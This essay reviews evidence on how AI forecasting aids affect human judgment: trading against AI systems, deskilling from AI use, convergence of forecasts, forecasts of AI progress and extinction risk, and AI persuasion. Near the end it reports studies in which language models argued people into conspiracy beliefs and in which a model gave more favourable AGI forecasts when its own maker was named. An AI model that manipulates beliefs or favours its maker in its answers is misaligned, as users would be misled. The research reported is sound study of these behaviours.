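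The gap between products will close if AI forecasters level off near the best humans, because general models will catch up. It will stay open if AI forecasters keep improving, though there may not be much accuracy left to gain. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates how good AI forecasters could become by comparing forecasting with past advances such as chess computers. It estimates that when skilled traders price an event at 50 percent and the event happens, the best possible AI would on average have given it a probability between 54 and 62 percent.

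The six-month figure applies to people who use the best general models. Free plans may run smaller or older models, and Metaculus found that better prompting can't raise an older model to the level of the newest ones, so the lag could be considerably longer for people on those plans.

### Trading against better forecasters

When two people forecast for their own purposes, one person's better forecast doesn't harm the other. But in a prediction market, one trader's gain is another's loss, apart from fees, so a trader can become more accurate and still end up poorer.

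Suppose an ordinary trader offers to buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the trader's price is 15 cents too high half the time and 15 cents too low the other half. If the people who accept these offers know no more than the trader, the trader breaks even on average. But someone with an accurate AI forecaster buys only when the price is too low and sells only when it is too high, so the trader loses 15 cents per contract on average. If the trader then gets an AI that cuts their error to 5 cents, they still lose 5 cents per contract. They are three times as accurate as at the start but worse off, because they now trade with someone who has better information.

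Here a six-month lag could be expensive, because the better-informed side chooses which trades to make. Speed adds to the advantage, since a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and work out what to bet, while an AI system can trade in hundreds of markets a week.

Company founders claim very large profits. One told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 percent. These claims are untested, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell a journalist or blogger, so they are weak evidence of what a typical automated trader earns. FutureSearch publishes the results of a portfolio of S&P 500 shares, but it is a paper portfolio, so nobody has to find a buyer or seller at the listed price.

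Asked whether the system could repeat its success, the first founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. If that is right, the earliest systems make the largest profits, and those profits shrink as good forecasts get cheaper. Ordinary traders could still lose just as much, with the money split among several competing systems. Trading records that separate automated accounts from manual ones would be much better evidence of who loses money to these systems.

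The same competition may benefit people who read a market's prices without trading. If automated traders correct mistakes faster, the market's free probability estimates become more accurate for everyone, including people who have never used AI. The market could therefore narrow the gap in judgment among its readers even while ordinary traders lose money in it.

Private negotiations have no public price for forecasts to improve. FutureSearch's documentation includes a forecast for buyers of a house in Melbourne listed at $575,000. In that forecast, offering $571,000 instead of $566,000 raised the chance that the seller would accept by 11 percentage points, and settling in 30 days instead of 90 raised it by 7. Buyers who know this can offer a quick settlement in place of most of the extra $5,000. A seller without the forecast might accept, but one who had it would know how much the buyers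 had to gain and could hold out for more.

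## What repeated use does to unaided skill and to the variety of forecasts

Using a chatbot for months may change how well people forecast without it, and if thousands of people consult the same few systems, their forecasts may start to share the same mistakes. Many of the experiments that found AI narrows performance gaps lasted less than an hour, which is too short to reveal either effect. Studies of students, programmers and doctors offer better evidence on skill, because researchers tested people again without the AI.

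### Students and programmers without the AI

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave Turkish high-school students either no AI or one of two GPT-4 maths assistants, one that would give the answer to any problem and one that gave only hints. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students solved 48 percent more practice problems with the assistant that gave answers, and 127 percent more with the one that gave hints, than students without AI. On a later test without AI, those who had been able to get answers scored 17 percent lower than students who had practised alone, while those who had got hints did no better than that group. These figures are averages, so they don't show whether weaker students lost more.

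In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though nobody had AI during either test. The gains lasted among students who mainly asked the AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. But only 9 percent of the AI users had it write for them, and they had chosen to work that way. In an earlier draft of the paper, gains tended to be larger among students with better grades and admission-test scores, which would widen the gap in unaided knowledge.

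Differences in time spent on the work probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Contractor and Reyes' two groups worked for equally long, whereas students at home can use AI to finish sooner. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used 30 months of records for 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county to compare score changes among students who started using AI with those among students who never did. Six months after starting, users scored 18 percent higher on homework and finished it 30 percent faster, but scored 20 percent lower on closed-book monthly exams. Their entrance-exam scores fell by a similar amount, but the full loss took two years to appear, so short experiments could miss most of it.

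The strongest students lost the most. The table shows the effect on exam scores as a percentage of the average score among students who did not use AI.

| Achievement before using AI | Monthly exams | Entrance exams |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | −16% | −11% |
| Strongest third | −24% | −18% |

AI therefore narrowed the gap in unaided ability by making everyone worse, with the best students declining most. Regression to the mean shouldn't explain this, because the researchers compared users with non-users who started at the same level.

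The size of the loss is harder to believe. Users' scores fell by 20 percent, but they saved only about 5 to 6 percent of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than other study and that students may have handed other work to AI as well. Students chose when to start using AI and reported the date themselves, although teachers had told them to check it against the registration dates in their AI tools. Some might have started using AI as they lost interest in school, although a fall this large was extremely rare among non-users. The direction of the effect is more credible because it matches the Turkish experiment. The losses were concentrated among the roughly four-fifths of established users who finished homework faster than the fastest non-users. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams.

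Adults can also finish a task without learning from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. The AI group scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, and they hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The AI group's average was lower at every level of experience, but only four participants had three years' experience or less, so the experiment can't show whether beginners lost more.

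Developers who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz. Those who asked it for explanations averaged at least 65 percent, about the same as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin identified these patterns by watching screen recordings, and only two to seven people followed each one. The groups with and without AI differed most on questions about finding errors in code. If forecasting works the same way, people who copy an AI's probabilities may become worse at noticing when it has misread a question.

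### Learning depends on AI-use skill

The self-study experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* tested whether the students who were already ahead learned most from AI. In it, 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineers, were asked to study how language models work for at least three hours a day over three days. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. On the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent.

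Students who were better at using AI gained more from ChatGPT, and beginners gained a lot only if they had this skill. Grades and earlier knowledge of the subject did not predict who gained more. ChatGPT therefore left the gap between students with good and bad grades about the same, but created one between skilled and unskilled users of AI. Ming suspected that the same was true of forecasters.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The paper describes AI-use skill as self-rated in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. The exam was about language models, so people who used them well may simply have known more about the subject. Twenty people left the group without ChatGPT before the exam, compared with nine in the group with it, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

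The researchers also tried to help beginners who had ChatGPT. They gave some a concept map listing the essential topics and a sensible order for studying them, and required others to study an extra hour a day.

| Beginners with ChatGPT | Average exam score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 38% | 22 points |
| Concept map | 45% | 14 points |
| Extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |

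The map raised the average, though the increase was only borderline significant, and it most helped people with little skill at using AI. The extra hour made no difference. A forecasting aid could offer a similar map by prompting users to check how often such events happen, exactly what the question covers and which recent news matters. The Good Judgment Project's short training module taught some of these habits and worked without AI.

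### Professionals who used AI for months

Researchers can rarely measure expert skill before and after AI is introduced, but they can in colonoscopy, because clinics record how often each doctor finds a growth. Software can now mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after.

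Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
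| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with the software. Their later score was better than their first, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The experienced doctors' scores did not change significantly. This may not contradict the Polish result, because the confidence intervals for the experienced doctors in the two studies overlap. Neither study assigned the software at random, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last period.

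Experienced lawyers seem to have learned from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Beginners may still benefit if they use AI at the right stage. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports a randomised trial of about 100 law students in which those who used AI early in a series of tasks did better later without it. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* outlines the trial.

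Loss of skill is more consistently linked to whether people still do the work that keeps them skilled than to how strong they were at the start. The Chinese students with the best marks lost most, and the Polish doctors who lost skill were all experienced, but the senior patent lawyers gained.

### What this means for forecasters

None of these studies tested forecasting. Xue and colleagues' study of financial analysts and Spiro's study of Metaculus forecasters both covered many months, but neither measured how well people forecast after losing access to an aid they had been using. The 30-month Chinese study is therefore a better guide to the effects of long use, although it concerned homework, which, unlike most forecasting, is designed to teach.

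The averaging model shows why a forecaster might not notice a loss of skill. Suppose that a year of copying an AI raises the weak forecaster's error variance from 0.090 to 0.108 and the strong one's from 0.010 to 0.015. If both still have the AI from the earlier example and weigh it optimally, the weak forecaster's aided error variance rises only from 0.0180 to 0.0186, while the strong one's rises from 0.0069 to 0.0090. The gap between their unaided forecasts grows from 0.080 to 0.093, but an employer who scored only the aided ones would see the gap shrink slightly, from 0.011 to 0.010.

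Writing down an estimate before consulting the AI would reveal a loss of unaided skill, but it would prevent one only if people put work into the estimate, because a hasty guess gives little or no practice.

### Whether a shared aid makes forecasts more alike

Evidence on whether AI makes people's work more alike comes mostly from writing, and the results conflict. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more similar to one another. Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with AI were no more alike than those by students without it, even though the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated was 22 points higher. Most of the AI users in their study asked for explanations and did at least some of the writing themselves, which may have kept the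 essays different.

Forecasts leave less room for variety than essays do. Two people can get different wording from the same chatbot, but if both copy a forecast of 70 percent, their forecasts are identical. People who move only part of the way towards the AI's answer also become more alike. If three people say 20, 50 and 80 percent, the AI says 60, and each moves halfway, they end up at 40, 55 and 70, which halves the range. In the experiment in which 1,500 people made economic decisions, people with opposite leanings converged in this way.

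Convergence helps when it removes individual mistakes, but shared advice can also damage the pooled forecast by leaving everyone with the AI's mistake. This may have happened with the noisy assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' trial.

#### What could preserve variety

People ask the same question in different ways, and those who know different facts should get different answers even from the same system. FutureSearch's subscriber forecast changed completely once the user added two sentences about the business. Bots built on the same model also performed very differently in Metaculus' tournaments, so their forecasts differed too.

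Suppose half of the AI's error variance comes from how each person asks and is independent between people, while the other half is the same for everyone. If 100 weak forecasters each give the AI a weight of 0.5, the error variance of their pooled forecast is about 0.0031, compared with 0.0059 if they all receive the same answer. Differences in how people ask therefore remove almost half of the pooled error variance, but the remainder is still more than three times the 0.0009 the group would have without AI.

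Leading AI models make similar forecasts, so using different ones adds less variety than it seems to. Systems that specialise in different subjects or places might differ more. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that combine what people know. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every environment, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. This result is theoretical, and the model leaves out the fact that real users choose chatbots because they are cheap or familiar.

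### Could shared advice erode what everyone knows?

Even if everyone's forecasts improve, people may stop producing the knowledge on which good forecasts depend. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which people can share, and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and when they will need the money. When people learn about their own situation, they also learn a little about the general subject, and others can then use that general knowledge. But people don't consider this benefit when they decide how much effort to put into learning.

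AI advice about a person's own situation gives them less reason to do research. Suppose, to simplify, that someone starts with an estimate that has a precision of 1 and stops researching when it reaches 5, because further work isn't worth the trouble. Without AI, their research adds 4. If the AI supplies 2, they add only 2, and if it supplies 4, they do no research at all. Their forecast is then as accurate as before and takes less work, so they are better off, but they no longer learn anything that others could use.

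Because general knowledge makes research worthwhile, people make even less effort as it declines, which reduces it further. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, an outcome the economists call knowledge collapse. People are best off with an AI of intermediate accuracy.

There is some evidence for the first step. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also cite research finding that people read and write less on Wikipedia about subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings show that people share less on two websites, but not that society as a whole knows less.

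*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects that the collapse depends on how readily people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The Chinese homework data give a rough indication, since most established users cut their effort sharply but about a fifth did not. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming that generations are identical and do not overlap. In reality, older people who learned without AI can pass on what they know.

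Another objection is that AI may produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar extend their model to allow for this, and some knowledge then survives the collapse. Forecasting has a further safeguard, since AI systems can learn from how events turn out whether or not anyone tried to predict them. But today's AI forecasters also depend on news reports and market prices. If traders stopped doing their own research and copied AI forecasts based on the market price, the price would contain less and less new information.

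The MIT Stone Center, which published the model, says it implies a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this remedy politically infeasible and recommends better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. In the model, better pooling of human knowledge always makes people better off. A forecasting site could improve pooling by collecting people's estimates and reasons before showing them an AI forecast, then publishing both. Estimize similarly collected users' estimates before showing them other users' forecasts.

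## Forecasts about AI progress and AI risk

Narrowing the gaps between forecasters improves public judgment only if the AI assistance is accurate. On most subjects, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. AI itself is harder to forecast, and both superforecasters and AI forecasters have expected slower progress than occurred. Much of the public argument about AI also concerns questions that nobody can score, such as whether it will cause human extinction.

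### The record on AI progress

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

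| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were ordinary yes/no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so the table is closer to evidence from one question than from four. For each outcome, the experts gave two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

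Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting on their own subjects had nearly identical accuracy. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both green technology and AI, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI. Expecting little change usually works well, and a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change beat the individual forecasters in this tournament.

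Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. It is hard to know how much to trust their forecasts, because they know about unreleased models but also profit from high expectations.

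Todd forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts on the same panel, but models had reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Todd's scoring is informal and covers forecasts Todd selected, including some that Todd got wrong.

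#### The Millennium Prize problems

Forecasters did especially badly on the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd gave a 7 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035, although that question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

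According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

The misses on tests, revenue and mathematics were nearly all in the same direction, which suggests they were not just chance. They also share a cause, which is that progress sped up after 2024 and many forecasters, including Todd, were unsure whether the faster pace would last. Alexander notes that some experts see no problem to explain, and an event with a true probability of 5 percent does happen one time in 20.

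Since AI forecasters made the same mistake, copying them would have worsened the forecasts of people who were closer to right. Suppose one person had given AI a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026, another had given it 1 percent, and both then moved halfway towards the AI forecasters' 5 percent. The first person's Brier score would have worsened from 0.49 to 0.68, while the second's would have improved only from 0.98 to 0.94. The gap between their scores would have roughly halved, almost entirely because the better forecaster's score got worse.

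#### Who is the stronger forecaster?

Some people without a superforecaster's record made good forecasts about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about it through an AI newsletter or social media. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
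| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters' predictions were close on mathematics and software but far too low on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in a year. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their task was easier than that of the 2022 tournament's participants because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. Some also knew that a new OpenAI model had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

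Superforecasters have the best general forecasting records, but people who paid close attention to AI would probably have been better guides to it. Who counts as a weaker or stronger forecaster can therefore depend on the subject. A forecasting aid that raises everyone to the superforecasters' level on elections might lower AI specialists to that level on AI.

### How far apart experts, superforecasters and the public are

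The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The table uses its April and May 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It shows AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
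|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected impact, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to benefit the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Between the two surveys, the gap in expected impact between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, because the public hardly changed its view. Apparently, superforecasters learned from a year of fast progress, while many ordinary people either didn't hear about it or didn't think it mattered.

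The public's date of 2037 for eight-hour tasks already looks late. By 8 May 2026, the best model could do tasks of just over three hours with 80 percent success, about what all three groups had expected for the end of the year. Todd predicted six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track. If so, reaching eight hours would take less than half a doubling more. Superforecasters' date of 2028 may also prove too late, but a member of the public who moved to it from 2037 would still be much closer. An aid that underestimates the pace of progress can therefore improve the judgment of people who underestimate it even more.

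*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Even in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median date for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it comes this century.

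People who give similar dates can also hold different opinions. In an earlier round of the panel, superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many people who gave early dates thought the event would mean little, partly because researchers keep testing new AI systems and one would eventually win by luck.

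### Forecasting what a policy would do

AI policymakers usually care more about how a law or treaty would change the chance of an event than about the chance itself. They can ask about this with a conditional forecast, the probability of one event if another happens. According to Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them in about late 2025. The AI systems seemed partly to misunderstand the questions.

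The experts Alexander consulted expect this to improve gradually. They thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess whether the AIs were better than the average smart person. The institute is working on a new test. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts, though no one yet knows how much to rely on them.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and Congress is more likely to pass a safety law if AI is dangerous.

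| | Dangerous AI | Fairly safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a disaster without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Chance of a disaster with the law | 10% | 1% |

Suppose a law would halve the risk of disaster whether or not AI is dangerous, but is more likely to pass if AI is dangerous. The correct forecast of disaster could then be 8.2 percent if the law passes and 5.6 percent if it doesn't. A reader who compared the two forecasts would wrongly think that the law raises the risk by almost half.

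The reader meant to ask a causal question about what would happen if Congress passed the law, whatever the state of AI. Here the answers are 5.5 percent with the law and 11 percent without it. A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by splitting the question into cases, as the table does. Ten yes/no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says that at least one company does something like this, but that no studies show how well it works.

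These answers are hard to score because the law either passes or doesn't, so only one of the two forecasts resolves, and the difference between them, which the policymaker wants to know, can't be checked. The institute's researchers plan to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Results from a game may not carry over to real policy, but they would show whether an AI system can tell the two kinds of question apart.

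Skill at using AI could widen the gap here. Two people with the same excellent aid could reach opposite conclusions about the same law because one asked the conditional question and the other asked the causal one. The person who asked the conditional question might never notice the difference. Some aids could remove the problem by asking users which question they mean, and FutureSearch added an explicitly causal option after seeing a draft of Astral Codex Ten's article on AI forecasters.

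### Extinction and loss of control

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, often called "p(doom)", vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that several AI company leaders have given figures of about 10 to 25 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was about 10 percent by 2100, and Metaculus forecasters put it at about 3 percent in March 2026. In a survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the answers ran from 0 to 100 percent. The questions were worded slightly differently, but that can't explain such a wide range.

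#### Why there is no useful score

Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction has not happened, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. A forecast of *p* then has a Brier score of *p*², where lower is better, so forecasts of 0, 10 and 70 percent score 0, 0.01 and 0.49. Although the Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, here it would reward a forecast of zero, even if the true risk was high and humanity was lucky.

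People could survive a loss of control, so in principle someone could score a forecast of one. But the forecast might not resolve until 2100, too late to inform policy, and there would be only one event to score. If the true risk is 10 percent, and one person forecasts 10 percent and another 5 percent, it would take nearly 600 independent events of this kind for the difference between their Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. This is the same calculation that gave 340 questions for a simpler comparison earlier.

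People also disagree about how to define the outcomes being forecast. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions and that writing them for AI takes a lot of work. Sempere thinks it helps to ask several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combine the answers into an index, but that this does not completely solve the problem for concepts such as disempowerment.

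Another solution is to ask forecasters what a panel will say later. In the 2026 survey, "artificial general intelligence" counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. This method makes a vague question scorable, but the score measures how well people predict the panel's opinion, which may depend on the choices offered. *A major flaw* (2025) criticises a question that asked panelists to predict which of three scenarios their colleagues would choose at the end of 2030, arguing that even the slowest scenario described something close to general intelligence.

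#### Why there is no gap to measure either

A gap in judgment quality is a difference in accuracy, so researchers can't measure it when they can't score the forecasts. They can still measure disagreement. If everyone asked the same AI system about extinction risk and adopted its answer, disagreement would vanish, but nobody could tell whether weaker judges had become as accurate as stronger ones or everyone had adopted the same mistake.

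So far, accuracy on questions that do resolve gives little indication of whom to trust on questions that don't. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Similarly, in Epoch AI's analysis, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025's questions as people who expected it later.

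This is weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk. The tournament measured accuracy on only 38 questions, and with so few, luck pulls any correlation towards zero. But it does mean that neither side can cite its record to support its view of that risk. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

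### Whether a conversation can change views of AI risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* cites research by Field finding that experts disagree about AI risk partly because some know the main AI safety arguments better than others. If so, an aid that explained the arguments could substantially change people's estimates, especially those of newcomers.

A public event at Harvard produced that pattern without AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk if AI development continues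 unimpeded was 70 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public.

The newcomers would probably have ended up with a much lower number if they had asked a chatbot. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. Letting them reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened the uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

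The models' median matches Ord's well-known estimate. The models may agree with one another because they weighed similar arguments or because they learned similar numbers from the same texts. Either way, a newcomer's opinion could depend heavily on whether they first heard about the risk from a campaigner or a chatbot, and there is no score to show which source brought them closer to the truth.

Experiments show that talking with an AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) replicates a method from earlier work by Costello and colleagues, in which a person describes a conspiracy theory they believe and the AI argues against it with reasons and evidence. To check that the fall in belief wasn't just regression to the mean, the researchers had a control group talk to the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Other groups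 learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, or got one message instead of a conversation.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were then randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, so a change of mind after talking to an AI doesn't show that the person is better informed. The researchers had the AI correct its false claims afterwards, but makers of ordinary chatbots have no obligation to do this for every conversation.

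*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to judge an AI's influence on questions that have no answer to check. Participants discuss policy proposals with a randomly assigned language model, and the researchers compare the change in their views with the change in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same proposals with one another. It is some reassurance if the AI moves people in the same direction as careful discussion does. Six of the twelve topics concern how chatbots deal with people, and using a chatbot could itself teach people something about AI, so the control group also talks to a chatbot, but about travel.

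### Would cheap aids improve public debate?

Astral Codex Ten argues for AI forecasters. Only a few institutions hire superforecasters, and only for a few important questions. With an AI forecaster, someone reading about a new law or charity could get a forecast about it in minutes. The public has a lot to gain, since in the 2022 tournament a sample of educated people did about as well as the bottom 3 percent of participants would have.

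The article also suggests that chatbots could forecast what the country would look like under each candidate and leave voters to decide which they prefer. A chatbot shouldn't tell anyone how to vote, since AI companies try to keep chatbots from giving opinions. The forecasts would come from whichever method does best on questions that resolve. That would work well for next year's unemployment rate, but less well for long-term AI risk, where the 2022 tournament found no link between accuracy and opinions. Comparing two candidates is also a causal question, and there is not yet evidence that AI forecasters can answer such questions.

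#### Whether people would listen

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that people will take advice from AI forecasters, because well-informed people already post false claims online that a short conversation with a chatbot would correct. He had the same trouble himself. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the US and China that would slow AI down and verify compliance by monitoring data centres, and they gave 1 percent and 2.2 percent. His movement has put much of its money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up on it.

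Alexander had a fair reason for doubting the forecast. The question was unlike those that AI forecasters have proved good at, and AI experts have beaten superforecasters on AI before. But anyone who dislikes a forecast can find a reason like that, so it is more convincing from someone who decided which subjects to distrust before seeing the number. The forecast also left open how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, which is what a funder needs to know. Raising it from 1 to 2 percent could be worth a great deal if the treaty is valuable enough.

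#### One shared error

If everyone consults similar systems, public opinion about AI could converge on a single wrong number. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert adopted the same forecast, with a typical expert's uncertainty, the total variation would fall by about half, and the group would look much surer even though nobody had learned anything.

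Most people have underestimated AI progress, and AI forecasting aids have too, though probably by less. Following the aids would therefore bring the public's forecasts closer to the truth, even though it would make people's errors more alike. This argument doesn't apply to the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody knows whether an estimate of 10 percent is too high or too low. On that question, people would do better to ask an aid for the strongest arguments on each side than for a number.

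#### The views of the companies that make the aids

AI companies have a commercial interest in what the public believes about AI, and their models' answers show some favouritism. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, in response to posts that tagged different companies. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 percent higher when the post tagged Anthropic, its maker. Google's Gemini showed the opposite tendency.

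An effect of this size hardly matters for accuracy, since even if it is 3.2 percentage points, it would add only about 0.001 to a forecaster's expected Brier score. But the experiment detects only favouritism that appears when someone names a company, so a model that was too optimistic about AI in every answer would look unbiased.

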